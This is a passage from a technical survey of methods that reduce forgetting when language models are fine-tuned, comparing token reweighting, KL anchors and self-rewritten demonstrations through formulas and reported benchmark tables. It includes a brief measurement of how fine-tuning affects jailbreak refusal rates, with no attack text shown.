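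The OpenBookQA result complicates the continuum, because Qwen2.5-14B scored 82% on these questions before training, yet SFT still did better when the labels were clean. So prior knowledge is a reason to discount unlikely tokens only if the demonstrations are less reliable than the model. An average over the whole dataset can't show which is more reliable for any one token. All these scores also measure only performance on the new task, so they don't show what the model forgot.

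### Confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, add a second measurement, the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. A demonstrated token can be unlikely because the model is unsure what comes next, or because it is sure of something else. Diao and colleagues call the second case a confident conflict and hold it responsible for most forgetting. A model rarely produces such conflicts in its own text, but they are much more common in demonstrations by another author. In the three-token example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the model writes C about once in a hundred tries.

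In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues excluded from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. This nearly eliminated the drop on general benchmarks, which is good evidence that these tokens contribute to it. But they report no run that excluded an equal number of other tokens, so some of the benefit may come from training on fewer tokens.

They attribute the damage to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce. But entropy has little effect on the size of the gradient at the logits. For a given probability of the demonstrated token, that gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times longer when the remaining probability is all on one token than when it is spread over many. If confident conflicts do more harm than other unlikely tokens, the cause is more likely what the update overwrites.

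The full method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), replaces the cut-off with a smooth weight. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens, divided by its largest possible value, $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. The example's entropy is 0.36, which gives a weight of 0.12. These are the resulting pushes on the demonstrated token's logit:

| Situation | Probability | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
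|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is sure of A, demonstration has A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Model is sure of A, demonstration has C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Model is torn between 20 equally likely tokens | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

EAFT differs most from DFT in the last row, where it learns at full strength. It even pushes C about twelve times as hard as DFT does.

For the main test, Diao and colleagues trained three models for ten epochs on 19,000 correct maths solutions written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The maths score averages results on two sets of competition problems and one set of school problems. The general score averages results on tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

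| Method | Qwen3-4B: maths / general | GLM4-9B: maths / general | Qwen2.5-32B: maths / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 / 81.1 | 34.5 / 76.6 | 43.8 / 84.8 |
| SFT | 69.4 / 76.5 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 66.5 / 81.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0 / 79.6 | 36.7 / 70.5 | 53.6 / 80.9 |
| DFT | 63.5 / 78.1 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 55.3 / 80.7 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / 80.1 | 39.4 / 72.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

EAFT retained the most on all three models and came within a point of SFT on maths. The 32-billion-parameter model is the most convincing case, because SFT produced a large gain there and EAFT nearly matched it. Qwen3-4B gained only a point from SFT, so it hardly tests whether a method can produce large gains. Two further experiments have the same limitation. On medical questions, SFT raised the score from 72.6 to 73.6 and EAFT raised it to 73.7, while general scores fell by 4.8 and 1.6 points respectively.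 On tool use, SFT gained 0.9 points and lost 6.3 elsewhere, while EAFT gained 0.3 and lost 3.6. For every method, Diao and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average over all the benchmarks, including the retention tests, so forgetting is probably somewhat larger in ordinary use.

The smooth weight matters. A variant that dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whether or not the demonstration agreed with the model, lowered Qwen3-4B's maths score to 65.6.

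Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, but not whether the model or the demonstration is right. Among the confident conflicts, Diao and colleagues found names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise. Rare terms are often what a specialist dataset should teach. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts, and that it preserves a model's confident errors along with its knowledge.

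### An anchor for DFT

Another approach is to leave the weights alone and limit how far the model may move overall. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT) adds such a limit to DFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The penalty compares the current model with the frozen starting model $\pi_0$ at every position of the demonstrations. It is a forward KL, so it grows when the current model stops giving probability to tokens that were likely under $\pi_0$. The penalty is there to limit drift under DFT, which gives tokens more weight as they become more likely. The added weight makes those tokens even more likely, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and the model drifts. During training on medical questions, the KL divergence from the starting model rose far higher under DFT than under ASFT.

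A small penalty does little to stop the model from learning a token eventually. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the value in the main experiments, repeated training on C in the example would raise its probability to about 0.95, where DFT and the anchor balance. A and B would share the rest in their original ratio of ten to one. But the first steps would still be as small as DFT's.

The medical scores below are for Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice tests, and the maths scores are for Qwen2.5-7B:

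| Method | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Llama-2-7B averaged 20.3 on code before training, 26.4 after SFT, 19.8 after DFT and 27.0 after ASFT. The anchor thus corrects DFT's weakness where the model knows little, which fits the continuum. The medical result with 10,000 examples is harder to understand. DFT alone lowered the score and adding an anchor to SFT did not improve it, but DFT with an anchor gained more than 10 points. Drift explains why DFT needs an anchor, but not why anchored DFT beat anchored SFT by 11 points on factual questions. The model may have already known many of the answers and mainly learned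 how to pick an option.

All these scores are on the kind of task the model was trained for, and the paper says it did not systematically examine which abilities the model loses. The frozen copy raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by about 24%. A lower-memory version trains only a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), so switching the add-on off recovers the starting model. This version needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5 on the medical tests.

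The company Writer used ASFT to teach tool use to a model with 744 billion parameters from a small set of transcripts. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) chose the method after twelve trial runs with SFT and ASFT, which they describe in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*. The finished model scored well above the company's previous one, but the two had different base models, so the comparison doesn't show what the anchor contributed.

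Their anchor differs from the original in one way that affects learning. It measures drift only at the demonstrated tokens, with the penalty $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. This penalises any rise in the very token that DFT is trying to raise. If $p_0$ is the token's starting probability and $K$ the strength of the anchor, the two cancel when

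$$p = K\left(1 - \frac{p_0}{p}\right)$$

At Writer's setting of $K = 0.1$, a token that starts with probability 0.01 would stall at about 0.011, if we ignore the effect of other tokens. Any token that starts below 0.025 would stall in the same way. Writer built its transcripts to resemble the model's own writing, so few of their tokens should start that low. But this anchor would be a poor choice for teaching new facts.

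### An anchor that moves

A fixed anchor pulls harder the more the model learns. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, propose a moving one, in a method they call Anchored Learning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model with ordinary SFT and freeze it.
2. Return to the original model. For each position in the training data, average its logits with those of the frozen SFT copy. The result is the anchor.
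3. Train the model for five epochs to match the anchor, using forward KL.
4. Compute a new anchor from the updated model and the same SFT copy, and repeat. The default is five rounds.

The effect is easy to follow if we average probabilities instead of logits. If C starts at probability 0.01 and the SFT copy gives it 0.97, the successive targets are 0.49, 0.73, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.94, each halfway between the current model's probability and the SFT copy's. Wang and colleagues prove that, for averaged probabilities, the KL divergence from each anchor to the current model is at most half the divergence from the SFT copy to the current model.

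They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on synthetic school maths (iGSM), medical calculations (MedCalc) or instruction following (IFEval). Each pair below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average of six other tests of knowledge, arithmetic and code:

| Method | iGSM | MedCalc | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 / 57.1 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 39.8 / 57.1 |
| SFT | 100.0 / 1.7 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 69.4 / 51.6 |
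| SFT, a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 55.4 |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 60.6 / 11.9 | 35.6 / 9.2 | 50.4 / 52.2 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 / 53.3 | 56.3 / 51.1 | 65.2 / 54.2 |

Anchored Learning is the best compromise in each column, though on the first two tasks lowering SFT's learning rate achieves most of the same benefit. The moving anchor has a clearer advantage when the model is trained on several tasks in sequence. After training on iGSM, MedCalc and then IFEval, the model still scored 70.0% on iGSM, compared with 33.0% for SFT at the low learning rate. Anchored Learning requires 1.5 to 2 times the training time and memory of SFT.

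The theory doesn't explain why this works. If the model matched every anchor exactly, it would become a copy of the SFT model, whose general score is close to zero. The method must therefore benefit from matching the SFT model only on the training text. Some of the damage on other tasks may come from carrying over the format of the training solutions. For example, after training on iGSM at the low learning rate, the model began a Countdown puzzle by defining variables, as iGSM solutions do, and got the sum wrong. The model trained with Anchored Learning solved the same puzzle.

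### New facts that displace old ones

The studies so far include little information that the model could not have known. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separate new facts from known ones in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first asked each model simple questions drawn from Wikipedia many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training, so the study measures factual forgetting.

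With SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts, but didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts. The forgetting therefore came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Their main remedy, which they call self-distillation, is to train the model for one epoch on the known facts, freeze a snapshot of it, and continue SFT on all the data with a forward KL penalty towards the snapshot. The snapshot generates no text and its prompt never includes the demonstration, so the method anchors the model to the snapshot rather than training it on its own answers. This cut the drop in performance on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with plain SFT, trailing by less than 1.5 points.

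A model can learn a fact even while a penalty holds it near a snapshot that doesn't know it, because the correct answer only has to be the most likely one. With the settings used here, and the original model as the snapshot, C's probability in the example would level off at about 0.63, well above A's. The penalty would make the model less certain of the new fact, but C would still be its top answer.

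Penalising changes to the weights didn't work nearly as well. The weight-based methods tested left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, against 91% with the output anchor. The anchor also helped on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with SFT and 1.7 with the anchor, which didn't reduce the quality of replies. If the new facts don't matter, training only the attention layers is simpler. This taught the question format and left held-out accuracy at 93%, while teaching just 1% of the unknown facts.

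Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names were spliced from real ones, like Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of them. After a million new facts, its score on real places had dropped by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 with the random labels. At 10,000 facts, they also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by random characters. The less a name resembled a real city in the model's internal representation, the less the model forgot, from 10.3 points for the full splices to 2.1 for the random labels.

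They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector $k$, its key, and each possible answer has a vector $u$. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes an old subject's score for answer $y$ by

$$\eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Teaching that Bergadena is in Greece thus makes Greece a likelier answer for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' keys. The random labels overlap little with any real city.

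This is a problem for any method that uses only the model's prediction for the demonstrated token. If a model assigns "Greece" the same low probability after "Bergadena" and after a random label, DFT gives both the same weight, though training on one fact does far more damage than training on the other. A penalty on output drift can be applied without identifying the harmful tokens in advance.

### Suppressing, reversing and extrapolating

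Li, He and colleagues object that token weights can only scale the ordinary SFT gradient on the logits. DFT and EAFT choose the weight differently, but neither makes it negative, so they can shrink a token's gradient but never reverse it, even when the token is an error. The objection doesn't apply to anchors, whose KL term lowers the demonstrated token's logit once its probability has risen above the anchor's.

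Their alternative is to finish SFT first and correct it afterwards. If $W$ is a weight matrix of the original model, $\Delta W$ the change that SFT made to it and $h$ its input, the corrected output is

$$W h + \lambda\, \Delta W h$$

A value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 weakens what the model learned, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 extrapolates it. SCALE freezes both $W$ and $\Delta W$ and trains a small gate for each matrix that sets $\lambda$ at every token. It trains the gates without labels to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, on the assumption that useful changes make those predictions more certain and harmful changes make them less certain.

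SCALE averaged 37.8, 43.6 and 36.6 on maths with three Qwen models, 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points above DFT, and it also had the best average on code. Much of this gain could come from sharpening, though. Lowering entropy favours tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.70 in the three-token example, so it favours only A. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that the signal pushes training in the wrong direction when the model leans towards a wrong answer. Like EAFT, SCALE relies on the model's confidence, so it cannot detect a correct fact to which a confident model gives a low probability.

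### The cost of a lower weight

DFT's own experiments did not test retention, but Wang, Sun and colleagues and Diao and colleagues both included it as a baseline. These are its gains on the new task and its losses on the general tests, in percentage points:

| Model and task | SFT: gain / loss | DFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, iGSM | 81.6 / 55.4 | 34.0 / 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedCalc | 44.1 / 54.5 | 1.2 / 12.8 |
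| Qwen2.5-3B, IFEval | 29.6 / 5.5 | 17.7 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 1.1 / 4.6 | −4.8 / 3.0 |
| GLM4-9B, maths | 5.6 / 6.0 | 1.9 / 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 22.7 / 3.2 | 11.5 / 4.1 |

DFT learned less than SFT in all six cases and forgot less in four. On iGSM it avoided a little over half of SFT's forgetting but also gave up a little over half of SFT's gain, which is no better than one might expect from training less. In the last two rows it forgot more than SFT, so smaller steps on unlikely tokens don't reliably prevent forgetting.

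The harm from giving unlikely tokens less weight is clearest on MedCalc. DFT raised accuracy from 13.3% to only 14.5%, and a method that skips unlikely tokens reached 14.7% but lost 9.9 points on the general tests. SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which still learns most strongly from unlikely tokens, reached 54.4% and lost 9.3 points on the general tests.

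## Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

Before training, the model can restate each demonstration in its own words, and SFT then uses the restatements. This changes the demonstrations themselves, whereas token weights and anchors change only how far the model moves towards them. Restating is meant to remove tokens that are unlikely only because the demonstrator writes differently from the model, while keeping those that carry new information.

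Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* and called it SDFT. (Shenfeld and colleagues later gave the same abbreviation to a different method, which trains on the model's own rollouts.)

### How rewriting works

1. Give the untrained model the task together with the demonstrated answer, and tell it to write its own response using that answer as a guide.
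2. Check the new version. In maths, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the one in the demonstration.
3. If the new version passes, put it in the dataset. If it fails, keep the original demonstration.
4. Run ordinary SFT on this dataset, with only the task in the prompt.

In symbols, the starting model $\pi_0$ writes a version $\tilde{y}$ with the demonstration $y^*$ in view, and the trained model learns to produce it without:

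$$\tilde{y} \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y^*), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

Suppose a user asks which currency people use in Bergadena, the invented Greek city from the previous section. The demonstration is "Euro (Bergadena: Greece)." The model might rewrite it as "Bergadena is a city in Greece, so people there use the euro." The answer is now a full sentence with the country before the currency, but both facts have to stay the same. Checking only the final answer would not catch a rewrite that moved Bergadena to Italy, because Italy also uses the euro.

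The model could have guessed every word in the good rewrite except "Greece". While rewriting, it gives "Greece" a high probability because the demonstration is in the prompt. During training, the demonstration is absent, so the probability drops back to perhaps 0.01, like that of token C in the three-token example. SFT then pushes the probability up at nearly full strength, whereas DFT would barely change it.

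For the same reason, the rewritten text is not quite on-policy. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a method as self-distillation if the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Here the teacher is the model before fine-tuning, with the answer in its prompt, so it writes things the model would not write without the answer.

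### New tasks, old tasks and refusals

Yang and colleagues mostly used Llama-2-7b-chat and trained only a small add-on to its weights (LoRA). They fine-tuned it on function calls (OpenFunctions), school maths (GSM8K) or programming (MagiCoder, with HumanEval as the test).

| Trained on | Method | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | SFT | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
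| OpenFunctions | Rewriting | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | SFT | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | Rewriting | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | SFT | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | Rewriting | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting taught each task about as well as SFT did and caused less forgetting in five of the six comparisons on other tasks. Some of these differences are small. The fall from 13.4 to 9.8 on HumanEval, for example, is six of its 164 problems. Some forgetting also remained with rewriting, most clearly after training on MagiCoder, when the function-calling score fell from 19.6 to 8.0.

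The effects on refusals and general chat were larger. Yang and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, a string of text designed to make a model comply. They also ran AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared the model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the result for SFT, then for rewriting:

| Trained on | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, jailbreak | AlpacaEval wins |
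|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions | 98.3 / 99.2 | 87.3 / 94.4 | 35.5 / 67.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 / 87.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 | 23.4 / 66.7 |
| MagiCoder | 96.7 / 97.9 | 83.7 / 88.7 | 76.5 / 76.1 |

SFT on school maths, which contains nothing harmful, reduced the model's resistance to jailbreaks by a third. Rewriting recovered about a third of that loss. Rewriting helped more on Dolly, a general set of instructions written by people, where the share of safe replies under jailbreak was 26.5% after SFT and 72.7% after rewriting. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights on GSM8K, the share was 37.3% after SFT and 63.5% after rewriting.

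The safety scores come from a keyword search and a fixed set of jailbreak strings. A change in wording can alter the keyword results even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Because rewriting is designed to preserve wording, these scores may somewhat overstate its safety benefit.

The AlpacaEval results probably reflect length and format. GSM8K solutions are only a few short lines, and a model that learns to write that way will lose to one that writes longer answers. In one published example, the model expanded a single sentence naming three types of machine learning into a numbered list with an explanation of each. General knowledge hardly changed after either kind of training, which also suggests that SFT mainly changed how the model replied.

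### The low-perplexity account

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, argue that self-written text protects a model because it contains few unlikely tokens. They measure this with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t \right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A text that the model predicts with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and a single token with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100.

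They compared the original solutions with two kinds of text written by the model itself. The first was rewrites of the solutions, made with Yang and colleagues' method, with incorrect rewrites discarded. The second was the model's own answers. The model answered each problem 32 times without seeing the solution, and they kept the correct answer with the lowest perplexity. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, average perplexity was 4.83 for the original solutions, 1.69 for the rewrites and 1.16 for the model's own answers. Rewriting lowered perplexity much less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the three averages were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. In the one MATH solution they plotted token by token, the rewrite's perplexity spikes were as high as the original's.

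If unlikely tokens cause the damage, deleting them from the original solutions should also help. Selective Token Masking (STM) leaves any token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4, out of the loss. This removes 20 to 24% of tokens. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on four other tasks, in percent:

| Training text | Gemma 2B, MBPP | Gemma 2B, MATH | Llama 8B, MBPP | Llama 8B, MATH |
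|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −21.8 / −38.2 | −22.8 / −36.7 | −2.2 / −34.7 | −17.8 / −14.1 |
| Rewritten | −4.7 / −3.2 | −28.8 / −14.1 | −9.6 / −5.3 | +4.8 / −1.1 |
| Own correct answers | +5.7 / −8.1 | +9.1 / −1.7 | +1.6 / +3.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 |
| Original, masked | 0.0 / +0.4 | +7.8 / −2.9 | +3.2 / −0.2 | +6.4 / −0.3 |

Masking preserved performance on the other tasks about as well as self-written text did. Llama 8B solved 72.6% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, 18.5% after SFT on the original MBPP solutions, and 75.4% after SFT on the same solutions with masking.

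But ordinary SFT is a weak baseline here, because it lowered accuracy on the trained task in all four columns. The best method raised that accuracy by less than a tenth. These experiments show how to avoid damaging a model that can already do the task, but they provide little evidence about how to teach it something new.

Wu, Tam and colleagues also masked an equal share of tokens at random, a control missing from Diao and colleagues' pilot. The effect of random masking depended on the model. For Llama 8B on MBPP, it left a loss of 40.4% on the other tasks, so it mattered which tokens were masked. For Gemma 2B, it cut the loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, which is most of the benefit. Masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.001 cut the loss to 2.9%.

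If this account is right, training on a model's own answers should also preserve its other skills when those answers are wrong, and the results fit this. Llama 8B still scored 77.0% on GSM8K after training on its own failed MBPP programs. Its MBPP accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, while training on correct answers raised it to 60.6%.

Unlike rewriting, masking can remove new facts from the loss. In the Bergadena example, STM would drop "Greece", so the model would get no direct signal to learn it. DFT has a milder form of this weakness.

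### Mixing predictions with and without the fact

*MIXSD* (2026) builds the training text one token at a time from two predictions by the untrained model. One has the new fact in the prompt and the other does not. At each position, a random draw decides which of them supplies the next token:

$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda \\ \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \lambda \end{cases}$$

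Both predictions continue the same text, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the resulting text. With $\lambda = 0$, every token comes from the prediction conditioned on the fact, which is close to plain rewriting. A larger $\lambda$ brings the text closer to what the model would have written without the fact.

The two predictions agree on most words but differ at the fact itself, where the model without the fact would write A instead of C. With $\lambda = 0.3$ this would make 30% of drafts wrong, so a program checks each draft and has the model try again up to ten times. If every attempt fails, the example is left out.

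The main test used facts about invented people, places and organisations. Each pair below gives the share of trained facts the model could recall, then its average on five tests of maths, code and knowledge:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0$ | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
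| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

On the two larger models, the $\lambda = 0$ version alone prevented about four fifths of SFT's forgetting, and the models learned almost as many facts. Mixing prevented a little more forgetting. On the smallest model, the $\lambda = 0$ version caused more forgetting than SFT, and only mixing helped.

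The SFT baseline had very short targets, little more than the answer in a fixed template, and much of the damage came from the model copying that template. After SFT, Qwen3-1.7B answered 96% of the AIME 2024 problems in this short form, with little or no reasoning. It also answered an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley", one of the invented places. Qwen3-4B fell from 94.2 to 33.2 on a maths test but only from 86.0 to 84.8 on code. Longer explanations by another author might also have prevented some of this, but the experiments don't include any.

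The token counts complicate the low-perplexity explanation. For Qwen3-8B, the SFT targets contained 1,027 tokens with a probability below 0.034% (42% of all tokens), while the MixSD targets with $\lambda = 0.3$ contained 959 (5%). So MixSD kept nearly all the surprising tokens but spread them over about seven times as much text. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, each surprising token counts for about a seventh as much, and the rest of the text trains the model on its ordinary writing.

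The two papers also disagree about how weight changes relate to forgetting. Wu, Tam and colleagues link retention to small weight changes, which were about 30 times smaller with masking than with SFT on Llama 8B. But on the invented facts, MixSD changed the weights more than SFT did and still caused less forgetting. *MIXSD* found that forgetting depended more on whether the changes fell on weights that strongly affect the model's existing predictions than on how large the changes were. The first measure correlated with forgetting at 0.56 to 0.82, depending on model size, while the size of the change correlated at 0.02 to 0.34.

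MixSD teaches procedures less reliably than facts. In another experiment, the model had to learn made-up operations on digits from worked solutions. Qwen3-4B reached 72.6% accuracy with SFT, 89.1% with MixSD at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 56.6% at $\lambda = 0.5$. Its averages on the five general tests were 16.6, 79.2 and 79.1, respectively. The untrained model would get many steps of a worked solution wrong, which may be why accuracy fell when too many of the tokens were its own.

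### Rewriting combined with on-policy distillation

Rewritten demonstrations are still fixed text, so they give the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, therefore combine rewriting with on-policy distillation:

1. The original model rewrites each demonstration. RAFT keeps the rewrite if its meaning is close enough to the original's, judged by a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between numerical representations of the two texts.
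2. A separate, stronger model merges the rewrite with the original answer. Several judge models score the result, and the merging model tries again if the score is too low.
3. The student trains on the merged answers with SFT. It also writes its own answers, and the original model, with the merged answer in its prompt, supplies target probabilities for every token of them.
4. An automatic weight keeps the SFT and distillation losses at about the same size.

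They trained three small models on questions from five domains, including law, business and science. The table gives average accuracy in the trained domain, then scores on MS-Bench (open-ended questions) and IFEval (instruction following):

| Model | Before training | SFT | Rewriting | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 10.6 / 68.0 / 31.2 | 12.8 / 61.5 / 24.9 | 13.1 / 60.3 / 25.2 | 17.2 / 66.8 / 31.4 |
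| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 / 46.0 / 51.2 | 15.1 / 36.8 / 49.9 | 14.5 / 36.1 / 48.8 | 16.5 / 40.1 / 51.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.6 / 52.5 / 55.5 | 17.1 / 31.5 / 53.4 | 17.4 / 33.6 / 53.8 | 21.6 / 43.2 / 53.9 |

RAFT beat SFT on all three measures with every model. Rewriting alone, which had looked very useful on Llama-2-7b-chat, performed almost the same as SFT. This may be because language models had written these questions and answers, so there was less unfamiliar style to remove.

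Most of RAFT's gain seems to come from the distillation. On SmolLM3-3B, averaged over three domains, SFT on the merged answers raised domain accuracy from 11.4 to 12.8 and IFEval from 24.6 to 26.9. Adding distillation raised them to 17.0 and 31.1. The domain tests look small, though. On one of them, SFT scored 13.1% and RAFT scored 19.7%, which correspond to 8 and 12 correct answers out of 61.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own samples

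SFT can harm a model even when it trains on its own unmodified answers, so foreign text is not the whole problem. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction-following tasks, at temperature 1.0, then ran SFT on the answers without filtering or editing them. The model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate, even though the answers came from exactly the distribution it already had and so left it nothing to learn.

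Thinking Machines' possible explanation is that the data match the model only on average. If the model draws each training token $v$, the pushes SFT applies to the logits, $\mathbf{1}[v = k] - p_k$, average to zero, but their average over a finite batch can differ from zero. In the three-token example, ten samples are all A about 35% of the time, and such a batch raises A's logit by 0.10 and lowers the other two. The model has then changed, but the data still come from the old version, so the training is slightly off-policy. They suggest that the errors then accumulate as they do in other off-policy training.

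The example doesn't fully support that last step. Once the model's probabilities have moved from $p$ to $p'$, the average push on each logit is $p_k - p'_k$, which points back towards $p$. The model should therefore fluctuate around its starting point, by more at higher learning rates, rather than keep drifting away. The results partly fit this, because the score stopped falling when the learning rate decayed, though it didn't recover before the rate reached zero.

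A finite dataset adds a bias that doesn't average out over repeated passes. Most prefixes in a long answer occur only once in the data, each followed by a single token, so the best fit gives that token a probability of 1 even if the model had given it 0.6. The same overconfidence may have harmed Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT. Runs with larger batches or more samples per prompt would help separate the two effects, but Thinking Machines report none, and their result covers only one benchmark.

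By contrast, the models in Wu, Tam and colleagues' study mostly kept their abilities after training on their own answers. Those answers were the most predictable of 32 attempts at a lower temperature, so they contained few unlikely tokens and gave small gradients. Sampling at temperature 1.0 produces more unlikely tokens. Training on a model's own text can therefore still change the model considerably, depending on how one samples and selects the text.

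A model's own text does seem to protect against forgetting better than text from elsewhere. In Thinking Machines' experiment with company documents, chat data made of Qwen3-8B's own answers to the Tulu 3 prompts preserved its instruction following better than answers by the larger Qwen3-32B. Yet no mixture fully preserved it, not even chat data alone. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that replay, which mixes earlier data into training, allows a high learning rate without much forgetting, but that limited model capacity keeps forgetting from falling below a certain level.

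### Demonstrations the model cannot restate

A model can restate an unfamiliar fact by copying it, but it may fail to restate a solution it doesn't understand. Llama 8B solved 213 of the 374 MBPP training tasks within 32 attempts per task. When shown the solutions, it produced correct rewrites for 327. The other 47 tasks are probably among the hardest, and so among those the model could learn the most from.

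When a rewrite failed the check, Wu, Tam and colleagues left the example out, so the model never trained on it. Yang and colleagues used the original demonstration instead, which brings back tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains the rewriter with reinforcement learning so that more rewrites pass the check and fewer originals are used. It reports less forgetting than with a fixed rewriting prompt.

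A rewrite can pass a correctness check and still contain errors. Wu, Tam and colleagues checked the final answers of the rewrites but not the reasoning before them. On MATH, Gemma 2B lost more accuracy when trained on its own rewrites than when trained on the original solutions, as one would expect if a small model garbled the steps. Open-ended answers are harder to check. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the demonstration lists Tennessee as a city, and the model copied the mistake. In another, the rewrite contains a false explanation of Python slicing, under which `a[1:3:2]` would return three items instead of at most one.

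RAFT's similarity filter is one way to catch such changes. On SmolLM3-3B in one domain, using the filter instead of accepting every rewrite raised domain accuracy from 13.3% to 19.7% and the MS-Bench score from 60.5% to 65.0%. But a filter for similar meaning would have accepted the Tennessee rewrite, because the mistake was already in the original.

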